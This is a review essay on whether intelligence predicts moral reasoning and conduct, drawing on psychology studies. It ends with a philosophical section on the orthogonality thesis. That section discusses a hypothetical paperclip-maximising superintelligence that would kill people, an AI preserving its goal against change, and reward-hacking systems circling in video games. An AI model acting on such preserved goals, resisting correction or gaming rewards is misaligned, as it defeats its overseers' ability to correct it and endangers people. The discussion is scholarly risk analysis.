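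The DIT measures more than verbal ability. Even a correlation of .50 with intelligence would leave 75% of the variance in DIT scores unexplained. About a fifth of the variance is probably measurement error, since the test's reliability is roughly .8, so more than half would still reflect stable differences that intelligence doesn't account for. Those differences might be in moral judgment, but they might also be in politics or a taste for principled language. Corcoran and colleagues found almost no relation between DIT scores and political orientation (−.07), though Rest's team had reported correlations of .40 to .60 with political attitudes.

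Sanders's team could still be right that verbal ability explains why gifted adolescents do so well. Two tests can measure different things overall, while one group's advantage comes entirely from what both measure. Verbal ability may also be part of good moral reasoning. Someone who knows the difference between revenge and punishment, or between an excuse and a justification, can make distinctions that other people miss. If researchers remove everything that correlates with verbal ability, they also remove this skill.

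Reading the questions aloud in simpler words would help to separate the two explanations. If the gifted adolescents' lead then disappeared, the original test was probably measuring how well they read. If they kept most of it, their verbal ability must have helped in some other way, perhaps with the reasoning itself.

### Are gifted children morally ahead?

Researchers were comparing gifted children with others long before the DIT existed. *Intelligence and Moral Development* begins its survey with a 1941 paper by Albert Wiggam, who claimed science had established that people become more moral as they become more intelligent. He based this on character tests that he didn't identify, and he gave no evidence that they were reliable.

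Later studies were more careful, and their results were more mixed. In 1956, Abraham Shumsky tested children on four parts of moral judgment. The most intelligent did better than children of average intelligence on two: judging an offence by more than the damage done, and understanding what rules mean. But on both, older children of average intelligence outscored younger ones of high intelligence, whereas Sanders's gifted adolescents outscored college freshmen. The tests may explain the difference, because a bright 13-year-old can read as well as an adult but has less experience of dealing with other people.

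In 1981, Frances Karnes and K. Eliot Brown gave gifted students the Defining Issues Test (DIT) and a Wechsler intelligence test, and found that the students seemed to reach a fairly high stage of moral reasoning earlier than their peers. When Narvaez compared middle-school students in 1993, those with high academic ability tended to score higher on the DIT, but not consistently. If academic ability set an upper limit on moral judgment, we would expect this inconsistency, and we would also expect students with low ability never to score high.

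Many of these studies have a problem with how researchers chose the gifted group. *Intelligence and Moral Development* criticises researchers for often treating "gifted" as a synonym for "intelligent" without saying what the children were gifted at. A gifted programme may include both musicians and mathematicians. Teachers often nominate the children, and may be influenced by a child's effort or family background. If children in the programme give better moral reasons, intelligence is only one possible explanation.

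In a 2022 Spanish study, Sylvia Sastre-Riba and Teresa Cámara-Pastor compared 21 children aged eight to ten from a university enrichment programme with 23 pupils from a public school, and reported that the first group had greater ethical sensitivity. This is weak evidence that intelligence explains the difference, because a professional judged which children were highly able without using a standard intelligence test, and the groups differed in schooling as well as ability. The researchers also measured sensitivity with a questionnaire about human rights, and a child may hold admirable views on rights but still fail to notice that a classmate is being left out.

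### What does each test count as a good answer?

Suppose a clever student named Nora takes four tests of morality. On the Defining Issues Test, she ranks principled considerations first and gets a high score. When an interviewer asks how she would feel if she had stolen from a classmate, she says she'd feel fine as long as nobody found out. In a dilemma about killing one person to save five, she refuses to kill. She agrees only mildly with most statements on a list about compassion, loyalty and purity, because she can think of exceptions. Nora could look morally advanced or morally deficient, depending on which test we use. Researchers have compared all four kinds of answer with intelligence, and much of their disagreement comes from the differences between the tests.

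The interviewer's question is about moral motive. Beißert and Hasselhorn asked 129 German children aged six to eight similar questions in 2016. *Intelligence and Moral Development* examines their study at length. About half the children came from gifted programmes, but the researchers tested everyone's intelligence instead of relying on the gifted label. This was wise because the groups' average IQs were only ten points apart, at 122 for the children in the programmes and 112 for the others.

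The children heard four stories, about stealing candy, refusing to share, hiding someone's property and picking on someone. Every child said all four acts were wrong. They then explained why, and said how they would feel if they had done the same thing and why. More intelligent children weren't more likely to give moral reasons, such as harm to the victim, instead of mentioning punishment or their own wishes, and they didn't expect to feel worse than other children did. Across the four stories, intelligence correlated at .04 with a score for moral motivation, which was highest for children who expected to feel bad for a moral reason.

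This result, from 129 children, makes a correlation of .30 to .50 very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one of about .20. The children may also have been intelligent enough already that more intelligence wouldn't help, since understanding why it's wrong to steal candy takes only modest reasoning. The intelligence test used only patterns and shapes, so the study doesn't show whether verbal ability makes a difference.

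*Intelligence and Moral Development* reasonably objects that this kind of pattern-finding is only one part of intelligence. It also criticizes the study for giving no reliability data on the interviews. That criticism is harder to accept, because the same review reports that two people who coded the children's reasons agreed closely (.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The dilemma about killing one person to save five tests whether people reach a particular verdict. Killing the one is the consequentialist choice (judging an act by its results), and refusing is the deontological choice (following duties and rights even when breaking them would produce a better outcome). The psychologist Joshua Greene and others have proposed an influential theory that refusing comes from a fast emotional reaction, while the consequentialist choice takes deliberate thought. If so, we might expect more intelligent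 people to make the consequentialist choice more often.

Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, found that intelligence was unrelated to the choices people made in moral dilemmas. In three studies, 421 Belgian undergraduates and 254 Americans recruited online responded to these dilemmas. As a measure of intelligence, the Belgians had 12 minutes to solve as many of 45 logic problems as they could, and the Americans took a ten-word vocabulary test. The overall correlation between intelligence and consequentialist choices was −.02. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses fit the data, favoured no relation over a positive one by about seven to one. Intelligence was also unrelated to deontological choices (.04).

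The odds ranged from about 3:1 to 200:1, depending on what the researchers assumed before seeing the data. Results also varied across the three studies more than chance would easily explain, although three studies are too few to estimate this variation well. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence makes people consequentialists.

Some earlier researchers found more consequentialist choices among people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of sums with tempting wrong answers, but others found no such link. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that where a link exists, it comes from people's willingness to think hard rather than their ability. That may be right, but they didn't measure willingness in these studies, so they reached this explanation by elimination.

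The Belgian and American results provide very little evidence about whether intelligent people reason better. Consequentialists think killing one person to save five is the better answer, but followers of Kant disagree. Kohlberg scored people's reasons rather than their verdicts to avoid taking sides in such disputes. If intelligence helped people find better arguments for whichever side they favoured, the Belgian and American studies might have found the same choices.

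Moral Foundations Theory traces moral judgment to a handful of basic intuitions, or foundations. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, reports on two British studies by Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates. The studies used a questionnaire that measures how strongly people hold moral convictions based on six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. In the first study, 463 people completed the questionnaire and, about two weeks later, took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. The second study had 857 new participants, and the researchers published their predictions in advance.

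People with higher scores on the reasoning tests gave all six foundations less importance, including care and equality. The associations were modest and, unlike those Dunkel and colleagues found with the DIT, were the same for men and women. Zakharin and Bates suggest that analytical thinking weakens people's moral intuitions. On this view, someone like Nora questions a feeling of disgust or loyalty that other people trust.

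But people who reason well may just be more reluctant to agree strongly with general statements of any kind. A careful reader of "Compassion is the most crucial virtue" might wonder about honesty and courage. Someone who reads every statement this way would score lower on every foundation without caring any less about other people. Dolan notes that both studies relied on self-reports, so they can't settle this.

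Results differ on other questionnaires. Reynolds, Makhanova and colleagues (2020), in *Bound together for God and country*, found that people who think less analytically endorse loyalty, authority and purity more strongly, but not care and fairness. They studied habits of thinking rather than ability. Among 15,552 Australian adults who took tests as part of a job application, those with higher general intelligence placed more value on benevolence and universal concern for others, and less on tradition, conformity and security. Job applicants have good reason to present themselves as kind, and more intelligent applicants may be better at doing so. Researchers also usually score that questionnaire by how much a person values one thing relative to others, which would remove the effect of a general reluctance to agree. More intelligent people may be less emphatic about morality as a whole while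 ranking care for others higher among their values.

### Could education explain the correlation?

Intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, and DIT scores rise with education. This could produce a correlation between intelligence and moral reasoning even if intelligence had no direct effect on it. Suppose intelligence correlates at .50 with years of schooling, and schooling correlates at .50 with DIT scores. If intelligence and DIT scores had no other connection, they would correlate at .25 (.50 × .50), almost exactly the correlation Corcoran and colleagues found.

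Whether this makes the correlation misleading depends on why some people get more schooling. If they stay at school because they are bright, and school then improves their moral reasoning, intelligence contributes indirectly, and controlling for schooling would hide that contribution. But if wealthy parents buy their children an education that raises both their test scores and their DIT scores, the children's intelligence may contribute nothing to their moral reasoning.

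Years of schooling can't be the whole explanation. Many participants in the pooled studies were students who had had similar amounts of it. More importantly, the gifted adolescents in Sanders's studies did better than freshmen with several more years of schooling. But these adolescents may have read more widely than most people their age, and a teenager can learn a good deal of political and moral argument from books.

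This kind of learning would also explain why crystallised intelligence predicts DIT scores better than fluid intelligence does. Someone who recognises the idea of a social contract as important has usually met it before, understood it and remembered it, rather than inventing it while filling in the questionnaire. Intelligence makes each of those steps easier, but even a very bright person will struggle to recognise the idea's importance if she has never come across it.

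Research on social attitudes offers some indirect evidence that more intelligent people reason better about moral questions. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) describes a study of parents who took an intelligence test and answered questions about obscenity, religious authority and strict discipline. Among those who had attended college, the more intelligent were much more likely to reject traditional norms, and the link grew stronger with more years of schooling. But people can reject traditional norms without reasoning well about them. Students may adopt the opinions common at universities, with the brightest adopting them fastest.

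Researchers at the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden propose that a society's moral opinions shift gradually as people hear new arguments, and that people with high cognitive ability shift sooner because they find the arguments easier to follow. If they are right, the gap in opinion between more and less intelligent people should be widest while an argument is spreading and should shrink once nearly everyone has heard it. The institute presents this as a theory and plans four studies to test it.

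School entry dates can help separate the effect of schooling from the effects of age and ability. Two children born a few days apart, on either side of the cutoff, can be a full school year apart. Because these children are almost the same age and did not choose when to start, the two groups should be similar in other respects if the sample is large. If those with the extra year gave better moral reasons, schooling would be the likely cause. If intelligence still predicted scores on a moral reasoning test that required little reading, among children in the same year at the same schools, Kohlberg's explanation would be much harder to dismiss.

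## Do people who reason better about morality behave better?

Kohlberg expected people at higher stages to act better as well as argue better. In 1972 he wrote that principled people cheat much less than others and are more likely to refuse an authority's order to hurt someone. The psychologist Augusto Blasi checked such claims in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), a review of research on delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other real-life conduct. By the usual count, 57 of the 75 studies he reviewed found that people who reasoned better about morality also behaved better. Blasi thought the evidence supported Kohlberg overall, but with qualifications in every area. The support was clearest for delinquency. He found little evidence that postconventional people are better than others at resisting pressure to conform in their actions.

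Counting studies doesn't measure how strong a link is, and it gives a study of 20 people the same weight as a study of 500. *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior* (Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo, 2015) updated Blasi's collection to 151 studies and averaged their results. Moral reasoning correlated at a little over .20 with altruism, real-life conduct and resistance to conformity, and less strongly with honesty. With a correlation of .20, the better reasoner in a random pair of people would also be the better behaved about 56% of the time.

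The link between moral reasoning and honesty may be weaker because people at every stage agree that cheating is wrong, though for different reasons, so better reasoning rarely changes their verdict. How much they owe a stranger who needs help is a harder question, and the quality of their reasoning is more likely to affect the answer.

### Chances to cheat

A correlation of .20 with a single act may understate how well moral reasoning predicts a person's conduct in general. In the 1920s, the researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, children marked their own papers after the researchers had secretly recorded the original answers. In another, they had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, a task so difficult that a high score meant the child had peeked. Children who cheated in one situation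 were often honest in another, and the correlations between different kinds of deception were only about .2. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations. Roger Burton reanalysed their data in 1963 and found signs of a modest general tendency towards honesty.

If single acts are poor evidence of a person's character, no measure can predict them well. Suppose moral reasoning correlates at .20 with each of ten acts, and the acts correlate at .20 with one another. Moral reasoning would then correlate at about .38 with a person's average conduct across the ten, because influences specific to each occasion partly cancel out. Most studies of moral reasoning and conduct observe people only once or twice, so the true correlation with everyday behaviour could be much stronger than .20.

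Hartshorne and May also found that more intelligent children cheated less. But a child who already knows the answers has little reason to change them, so the result may have nothing to do with honesty. Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol, whose work Dunkel and colleagues cite as evidence that intelligence predicts moral action, avoided this problem by using a die, since intelligence doesn't help anyone roll a high number. They asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll it in private and report the result. Each point let a soldier leave half an hour earlier on Thursday afternoon. Nobody could tell whether a particular soldier had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5, so a higher group average meant more lies or bigger ones. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance assessment were more honest on average. Ruffle and Tobol found the same pattern in 156 civilians who rolled for cash.

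This is good evidence that cognitive ability is associated with honesty in at least one setting, but it isn't evidence that moral reasoning explains the connection. A clever soldier may report a three because he thinks lying is wrong or because he expects a six to look suspicious to the coordinator he sees every week, and the die-roll task can't distinguish these motives.

### Does better moral reasoning keep young people out of trouble?

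The largest correlations come from research on crime. *Moral reasoning in adolescent offenders* (Férriz Romeral, Sobral Fernández and Gómez Fraguela, 2018) combined 72 studies carried out between 1944 and 2016, with 9,819 young people. Those with worse moral reasoning were more likely to have an official record of offending. The correlation between moral reasoning and having a record was −.336 after correction for measurement error.

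Some of this probably comes from how researchers measured moral reasoning. The correlation was −.374 when participants had to produce their own reasons, as in Kohlberg's interview, and −.257 when they only had to recognise good reasons, as on the DIT. Férriz Romeral and colleagues think that tests requiring people to produce a judgment distinguish offenders from others more clearly. They may be right, but a boy who has missed years of school is also at a disadvantage when an adult keeps asking him to explain himself.

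Their statistical check also suggested publication bias, with studies that found null results going unpublished. Many of the offenders were in institutions when researchers tested them. Férriz Romeral and colleagues suggest that living among other offenders makes it easier to excuse harm. If so, detention could be a cause of weaker moral reasoning as well as a result of it.

Studies that measure moral reasoning first and count later offences at least rule out the possibility that those offences shaped the reasoning. *Moral development and recidivism* pooled 19 studies of 15,992 offenders and found that those with more mature moral development reoffended less. The correlation was .20 for moral cognition and only .11 for moral emotion. This difference is surprising if offenders understand right and wrong well and lack only guilt or sympathy. But the correlation for emotion may be lower because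 guilt is hard to measure in someone who knows that remorse may help his case, and poor measurement lowers correlations.

Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo infer from such correlations that promoting moral reasoning is "a sound strategy" against immorality. That would follow only if improving someone's moral reasoning changed their behaviour. Some programmes for young offenders have tried to change behaviour this way, mostly through group discussion. *Intelligence and Moral Development* recounts a case from a juvenile corrections centre, where a young man called Mac shouted obscenities at a staff member who wanted to inspect his bag, which held irreplaceable photographs of his grandmother. The others in his group understood why he was upset, but pointed out that he hadn't considered the staff member's side. She was following a rule about contraband, and he had no reason to think she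 would take the photographs.

*Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior* (Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues, 2023) collected 20 studies that compared such programmes with a control group. The programmes raised moral judgment by 0.39 standard deviations, enough to put the average participant ahead of about 65% of the control group. Their effect on reoffending was 0.03 standard deviations, which is close to zero, although the margin of error includes a small benefit.

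The studies can't show whether the young people learned to reason better and still went on offending, because 11 of them measured moral judgment, 11 measured reoffending and only two measured both. In the three studies of moral judgment that assigned participants at random, the programmes raised it by only 0.03, compared with 0.49 in the others. With so few randomised trials, this difference could be chance, but it suggests that the programmes may have failed to reduce crime partly because they did little to improve moral judgment. The studies are therefore not a fair test of whether better reasoning causes better conduct, and they provide no good evidence that it does.

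Another reason for the failure, according to Heynen and colleagues, is that offending has many causes, including trauma and poor impulse control. A boy who hits people when he loses his temper may need help controlling it more than he needs help with moral reasoning.

### Knowing what is wrong and doing it anyway

Psychopathy is a combination of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. If people with these traits behave badly because they don't understand morality, they should do badly on tests of moral judgment. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found only weak links. Psychopathy correlated at .16 with unusual choices in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and at .10 with poorer moral reasoning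 on Kohlberg-style tests.

Even these small correlations may be too high. Marshall and colleagues describe both as statistically significant in their abstract, but in their results section they report a *p* value of .11 for moral reasoning, above the usual threshold of .05. Across both kinds of test, the average correlation was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones, a difference that just missed significance. The correlation for dilemmas is also hard to interpret as a moral failing, because Marshall and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of counting the consequentialist choice as the psychopathic one.

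Psychopathy seems to have some connection to moral reasoning. In the five studies that used the DIT's P-score, more psychopathic people gave less weight to principled considerations (−.22). But results varied enormously, and in one 1977 study psychopathic participants scored higher than others on Kohlberg's interview. Across the studies, only about one participant in ten came from a prison or psychiatric sample. The rest were mostly students and members of the public with varying levels of psychopathy. Marshall and colleagues found no difference between the kinds of sample, but with so few offenders they could easily have missed one.

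One explanation is that psychopathic people understand morality but don't care about it. Maaike Cima and colleagues proposed this in 2010, after finding that psychopathic offenders judged dilemmas much as other people did. Another is that psychopathic people may have learned which answers others expect. Marshall and colleagues quote an older description of psychopaths as people who "know the words, but not the music". It's hard to distinguish these explanations using hypothetical stories, since anyone who can recite the accepted view of the Heinz dilemma will get credit for it. When researchers asked people which concerns matter to them, more psychopathic people rated harm as less important (−.26), and this was the largest gap. That fits the first explanation, but they also rated fairness, purity and authority as less important, and the difference between harm and the others wasn't clear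 enough to support a strong conclusion.

Cases involving brain damage are rarer and more dramatic. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, was damaged before they were 16 months old. One had been run over by a vehicle, and the other had had a tumour removed. Both grew up in stable homes and had normal intelligence, but they lied and stole from an early age. Punishment did not change their behaviour, and neither showed much guilt.

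The two patients Anderson's team studied had moral judgment as poor as their conduct. When given Kohlberg's dilemmas, they reasoned at the preconventional level, mainly about avoiding punishment. Writers often cite them as evidence that people can know right from wrong and still behave terribly, but the results don't support that. Two cases are enough to show that normal intelligence isn't sufficient for mature moral judgment, but much too few to establish that their brain damage caused the problem. In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger group, where patients with early damage approved more self-serving violations of moral rules than patients whose damage came in adulthood.

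A better example of good judgment without good conduct is a patient known as EVR, who lost part of his frontal lobes in a tumour operation at 35. He had been a successful accountant with a family. Afterwards he made a series of foolish decisions that lost him his job, his savings and his marriage. Yet he remained highly intelligent, and in 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio found that he could still discuss social and moral problems well, including Kohlberg's. Although EVR was more reckless than wicked, his case and the two early ones together suggest that people need this part of the brain to learn moral reasoning, and still need it afterwards to act sensibly.

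### Are ethics professors better people?

Professors of ethics get more practice at moral reasoning than almost anyone. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in unrelated fields. They asked about voting, calling one's mother, giving to charity, answering students' emails and other matters. They also checked some of this behavior directly, for instance by sending the professors emails that appeared to come from students and counting the replies. Overall, the ethicists behaved no better than the other professors.

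Opinion and behaviour differed most sharply on eating meat. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, not clearly different from 33% of other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. Philip Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and also found that ethicists behaved no better on most questions. The exception was meat, which the ethicists both disapproved of more and reported eating less.

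These surveys count against Kohlberg less than they seem to. Chemistry professors also reason well compared with the general population, so the ethicists and their colleagues in other fields may have differed little in moral stage. We also don't know how the ethicists would have behaved if they had studied something else, and people who find morality difficult may be drawn to it as a subject. The surveys do count against the hope that, among people who can already argue well, more skill and study will noticeably improve their conduct.

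### Reading minds in order to deceive

Perspective-taking helps people to be considerate, but it can also help them lie. To deceive someone, a child has to realise that the other person could come to believe something false. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding, Henry Wellman and colleagues tested whether teaching children about minds would lead them to deceive. Chinese three-year-olds played a hiding game in which they could win a treat by misleading an adult about where it was. The researchers selected children who never did so, then gave some of them several training sessions about what people believe and want, while others learned about physical concepts. The children taught about minds began to deceive the adult regularly, and still did so more than a month later. Most children in the other group remained more honest.

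Ding and colleagues taught the cognitive ability and then observed what happened to behaviour, a strength that nearly all other research on moral reasoning lacks. Before the training, the three-year-olds had been honest because they didn't know how to deceive. The group was small, and misleading an opponent is arguably fair play in the game they played, so we shouldn't conclude that the training made the children less moral. But the experiment does refute the idea that a gain in perspective-taking by itself makes children more honest.

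Some bullies may use the same ability to understand what others think and feel. A child who gets others to exclude a classmate has to know what will hurt, who will join in and what the teacher will believe. In 1999, Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham tested 193 children aged seven to ten with stories that required them to work out what characters believed or felt. The children whom classmates had identified as ringleaders did better than their followers and the victims. This went against the way psychologists had tended to think of bullies, as socially clumsy children who misread other people.

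Later research suggests that these ringleaders aren't typical. Sania Shakoor and colleagues followed more than 2,000 British children and found that those with poorer theory of mind at five were somewhat more likely to be bullies, victims or both by early adolescence. But for children who were only bullies, the link largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for factors such as family background. A good theory of mind doesn't turn children into bullies or prevent them from bullying, but it probably makes those who choose to bully more effective at it.

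### Three explanations of the gap

Suppose Priya discovers that her firm has overcharged an elderly customer. She thinks the firm should return the money, but she says nothing. Psychologists have offered at least three explanations for why people fail to act on their moral judgments.

Kohlberg, writing with Daniel Candee in 1984, would look for a missing step in her judgment. They argued that people decide first whether an act is right, and then whether they personally have a responsibility to do it. Priya may have concluded that the billing department should deal with the matter. Kohlberg and Candee thought that people at higher stages find fewer excuses of this kind, so the gap between judgment and action should shrink as moral reasoning develops. (Habermas, as Section 3 described, expected the gap to be widest among principled people.)

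Their best-known evidence came from students at Berkeley in 1964, when free speech protesters occupied a university building. Only about one in ten of the students at Stage 3 had joined the sit-in, compared with nearly three quarters of those between Stages 4 and 5. Among the students who thought that sitting in was right, those at higher stages were also much more likely to have done it, as the theory predicts. But under the original scoring of the interviews, many Stage 2 students had also joined, which didn't fit the theory, and this group disappeared only when the scoring was revised. Politics also complicates the result, because left-wing students were more likely to favour the protest and their answers may have sounded more postconventional to the scorers.

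On Blasi's account, Priya lacks a motive. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* describes how he called this problem the judgment-action gap and proposed moral identity to bridge it. People have a strong moral identity if being honest, fair or kind is central to how they see themselves. If Priya sees herself above all as an honest person, staying silent will feel like betraying herself, and she will want to speak up to end that feeling. If she sees herself mainly as a good employee, she can admit that she ought to speak up and still be quite comfortable staying silent.

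Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, tested this idea against 111 studies. The average correlation between moral identity and moral behaviour was .22, and it was about as strong for helping others as for avoiding harm. The correlation for moral reasoning is almost exactly the same, so moral identity predicts behaviour no better than reasoning does, although it was supposed to close the gap between reasoning and behaviour. The two together might still predict behaviour better than either does alone, if they identify different people as likely to behave morally. The correlation was smallest in studies that measured moral identity indirectly or tried to prompt it, so part of the correlation in the other studies may come from people who describe both their character and their conduct in flattering terms.

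The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks both accounts are wrong to start with reasoning. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he argued that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then look for reasons to support them. His account is called social intuitionism because he thought reasons mainly affect judgments when one person's argument triggers a new intuition in another. On this view, Priya felt loyal to her boss from the start, and her talk about the billing department came afterwards. A Kohlberg interview would measure how well she defends her judgments, which has little to do with how she arrives at them, so we should expect only a weak correlation with behaviour.

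Haidt's most famous evidence is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people immediately say this is wrong. When an interviewer points out that no child could result and nobody was hurt, many give up their reasons one by one but still say it is wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. Edward Royzman and colleagues showed in 2015 that it is less strange than it seems, because many people don't believe the pair came to no harm. Someone who thinks the story is unrealistic has a reason for her judgment, even if the interviewer refuses to accept it.

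Haidt also pointed to psychopaths, who can reason but lack the feelings that usually guide moral judgment. The small correlations that Marshall and colleagues found fit his account rather well. The research on reoffending fits it less well, since moral cognition predicted later offences better than moral emotion did. Different explanations could also be right for different people, because an observer couldn't tell from Priya's silence whether she misjudged whose responsibility it was, didn't care enough or never really judged the overcharging to be wrong.

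### Can an argument change what people do?

Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a new moral view, but he thought this was rare outside philosophy. In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tried to prompt such reasoning with the story of Julie and Mark. They gave people either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. When people could answer immediately, the quality of the argument made little difference. When they had to wait two minutes first, the strong argument made them more accepting of the siblings than the weak one did. People can evidently respond to the merits of a moral argument, even about incest, if they have to stop and think.

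Changing behaviour is harder, and an argument that influences one listener may have no effect on another. Rothman (1976) exposed 144 boys in the seventh to ninth grades to statements of moral reasoning and then observed what they chose to do. The statements affected boys at two moral stages differently.

The most encouraging result comes from Schwitzgebel, who had found little sign of virtue in ethics professors. He, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned more than 1,000 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article and discussed it for less than an hour. The researchers then examined records of the students' campus purchases. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The students could also watch a short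 film arguing for vegetarianism, so some of them may have responded more to the film than to the philosophy.

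## Must a more intelligent agent be more moral, whatever it is made of?

The people in the last three sections differed in intelligence, but they all had human brains, and nearly all of them grew up among parents, teachers and friends. If cleverer people reason slightly better about morality, the cause could be intelligence alone or intelligence combined with a human brain and upbringing. Studies of people can't separate the two. Philosophers have tried to separate them by argument, usually by imagining a superintelligence, an agent far better than people at almost every kind of thinking.

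### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike money, which most people want for what it buys. His best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would turn even people into paperclips if it could.

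The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system whose main goal is to be unintelligent won't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also avoids the word "rational", because some philosophers think certain goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. His preferences may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning how to satisfy them.

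According to the thesis, intelligence isn't sufficient for good goals. This is compatible with Kohlberg's claim that some moral reasoning requires logic, and it doesn't show which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely. For example, a poisoner could use a surgeon's skill equally well, but few surgeons are poisoners, because of who enters the profession and how it trains them.

The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people who worry about AI for often confusing three claims: that a highly intelligent agent with terrible goals is possible, that there is a substantial chance of one, and that intelligence and goals are unrelated. In the writer's informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to mean that there is little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When a second poll worded the question differently, 10 of 13 chose answers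 about what is possible. The essay also gives reasons to expect some relationship, including that nearly all AI developers want systems that don't harm people, and that it may be very hard to build a good model of social life without also acquiring some sense of social responsibility. The last suggestion is speculative, but arguments about what is possible can't rule it out.

### Wouldn't it see that its goal was wrong?

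One argument that a superintelligence would have to be moral goes like this:

1. A superintelligence is far better than people at every kind of thinking.
2. Moral reasoning is a kind of thinking.
3. So a superintelligence would recognise that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong.
4. An agent that recognises that its goal is wrong gives the goal up.
5. So a superintelligence wouldn't kill everyone to make paperclips.

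Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, is willing to grant the first three steps but rejects the fourth. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone alive and still have no motive to act on them. It would also have a motive to keep its current goal. In a summary for general readers, Dung compares this to wanting your football team to win. That gives you a reason to keep wanting it, because if you stopped, you might join the other side and your old team would be more likely to lose. An agent that wants only paperclips would judge any proposed change of goal by how it would affect the number of paperclips produced, and most changes would reduce that number.

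An intelligent agent usually keeps its final goal, but not always. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines an AI whose goal is to make paperclips being captured by a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems. The captor promises to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts the preservation of ecosystems as its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the paperclip maker refuses. The paperclip maker agrees and rewrites its goal for the sake of the paperclips, not because of any moral insight.

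People sometimes give up a final goal because they come to think it is wrong. A man brought up to value his family's honour above everything may decide that it isn't worth a life. In one of his two replies, Dung suggests that human final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody reasons away. This is unconvincing, since a hunger striker still feels hungry but no longer lets hunger decide what she does.

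He also replies that AI systems may get their goals separately from their abilities. In reinforcement learning, designers choose a rule for awarding points, and the system becomes skilled at whatever earns them. Some systems have learned to collect points in video games by moving in circles forever instead of playing as intended.

This is evidence that skill can serve a pointless goal, but it comes from narrow skills. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real problems from an arbitrary reward. A reward also shapes what a system does during training, but the system may not aim at that reward afterwards. And the football argument assumes an agent that consults one clear final goal before every decision. People have many half-formed aims, and often revise one because it conflicts with another. An AI model trained on human writing may be more like them in this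 respect than like the paperclip maker.

A single possible paperclip maker would still be enough to show that a superintelligence needn't be moral. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, makes the more modest claim that it probably would be. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally important facts depend on each other, so a system without the moral ability would have trouble with other kinds of thinking. Dung answers that this concerns what a system understands, not what it wants. This reply seems a little hasty, because responding properly to someone's pain normally includes wanting to do something about it. The main difficulty for Railton is that he relies partly on cognitive deficits in psychopaths, and the links between psychopathy and moral reasoning in Section 6 were weak.

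### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how people use the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The usual argument that AI endangers humanity combines this thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. We believe the premise about control because we imagine something like ourselves but cleverer, with what they call general intelligence. We believe the orthogonality thesis because we imagine something like a chess program, with what they call instrumental intelligence, which finds the best means to an end without evaluating the end itself. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

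A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask herself whether this was worth doing, and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why something with greater general intelligence couldn't do the same. They conclude only that the usual argument fails to show a superintelligence would be dangerous, not that it would be good, and they accept that badly designed AI could do a great deal of damage.

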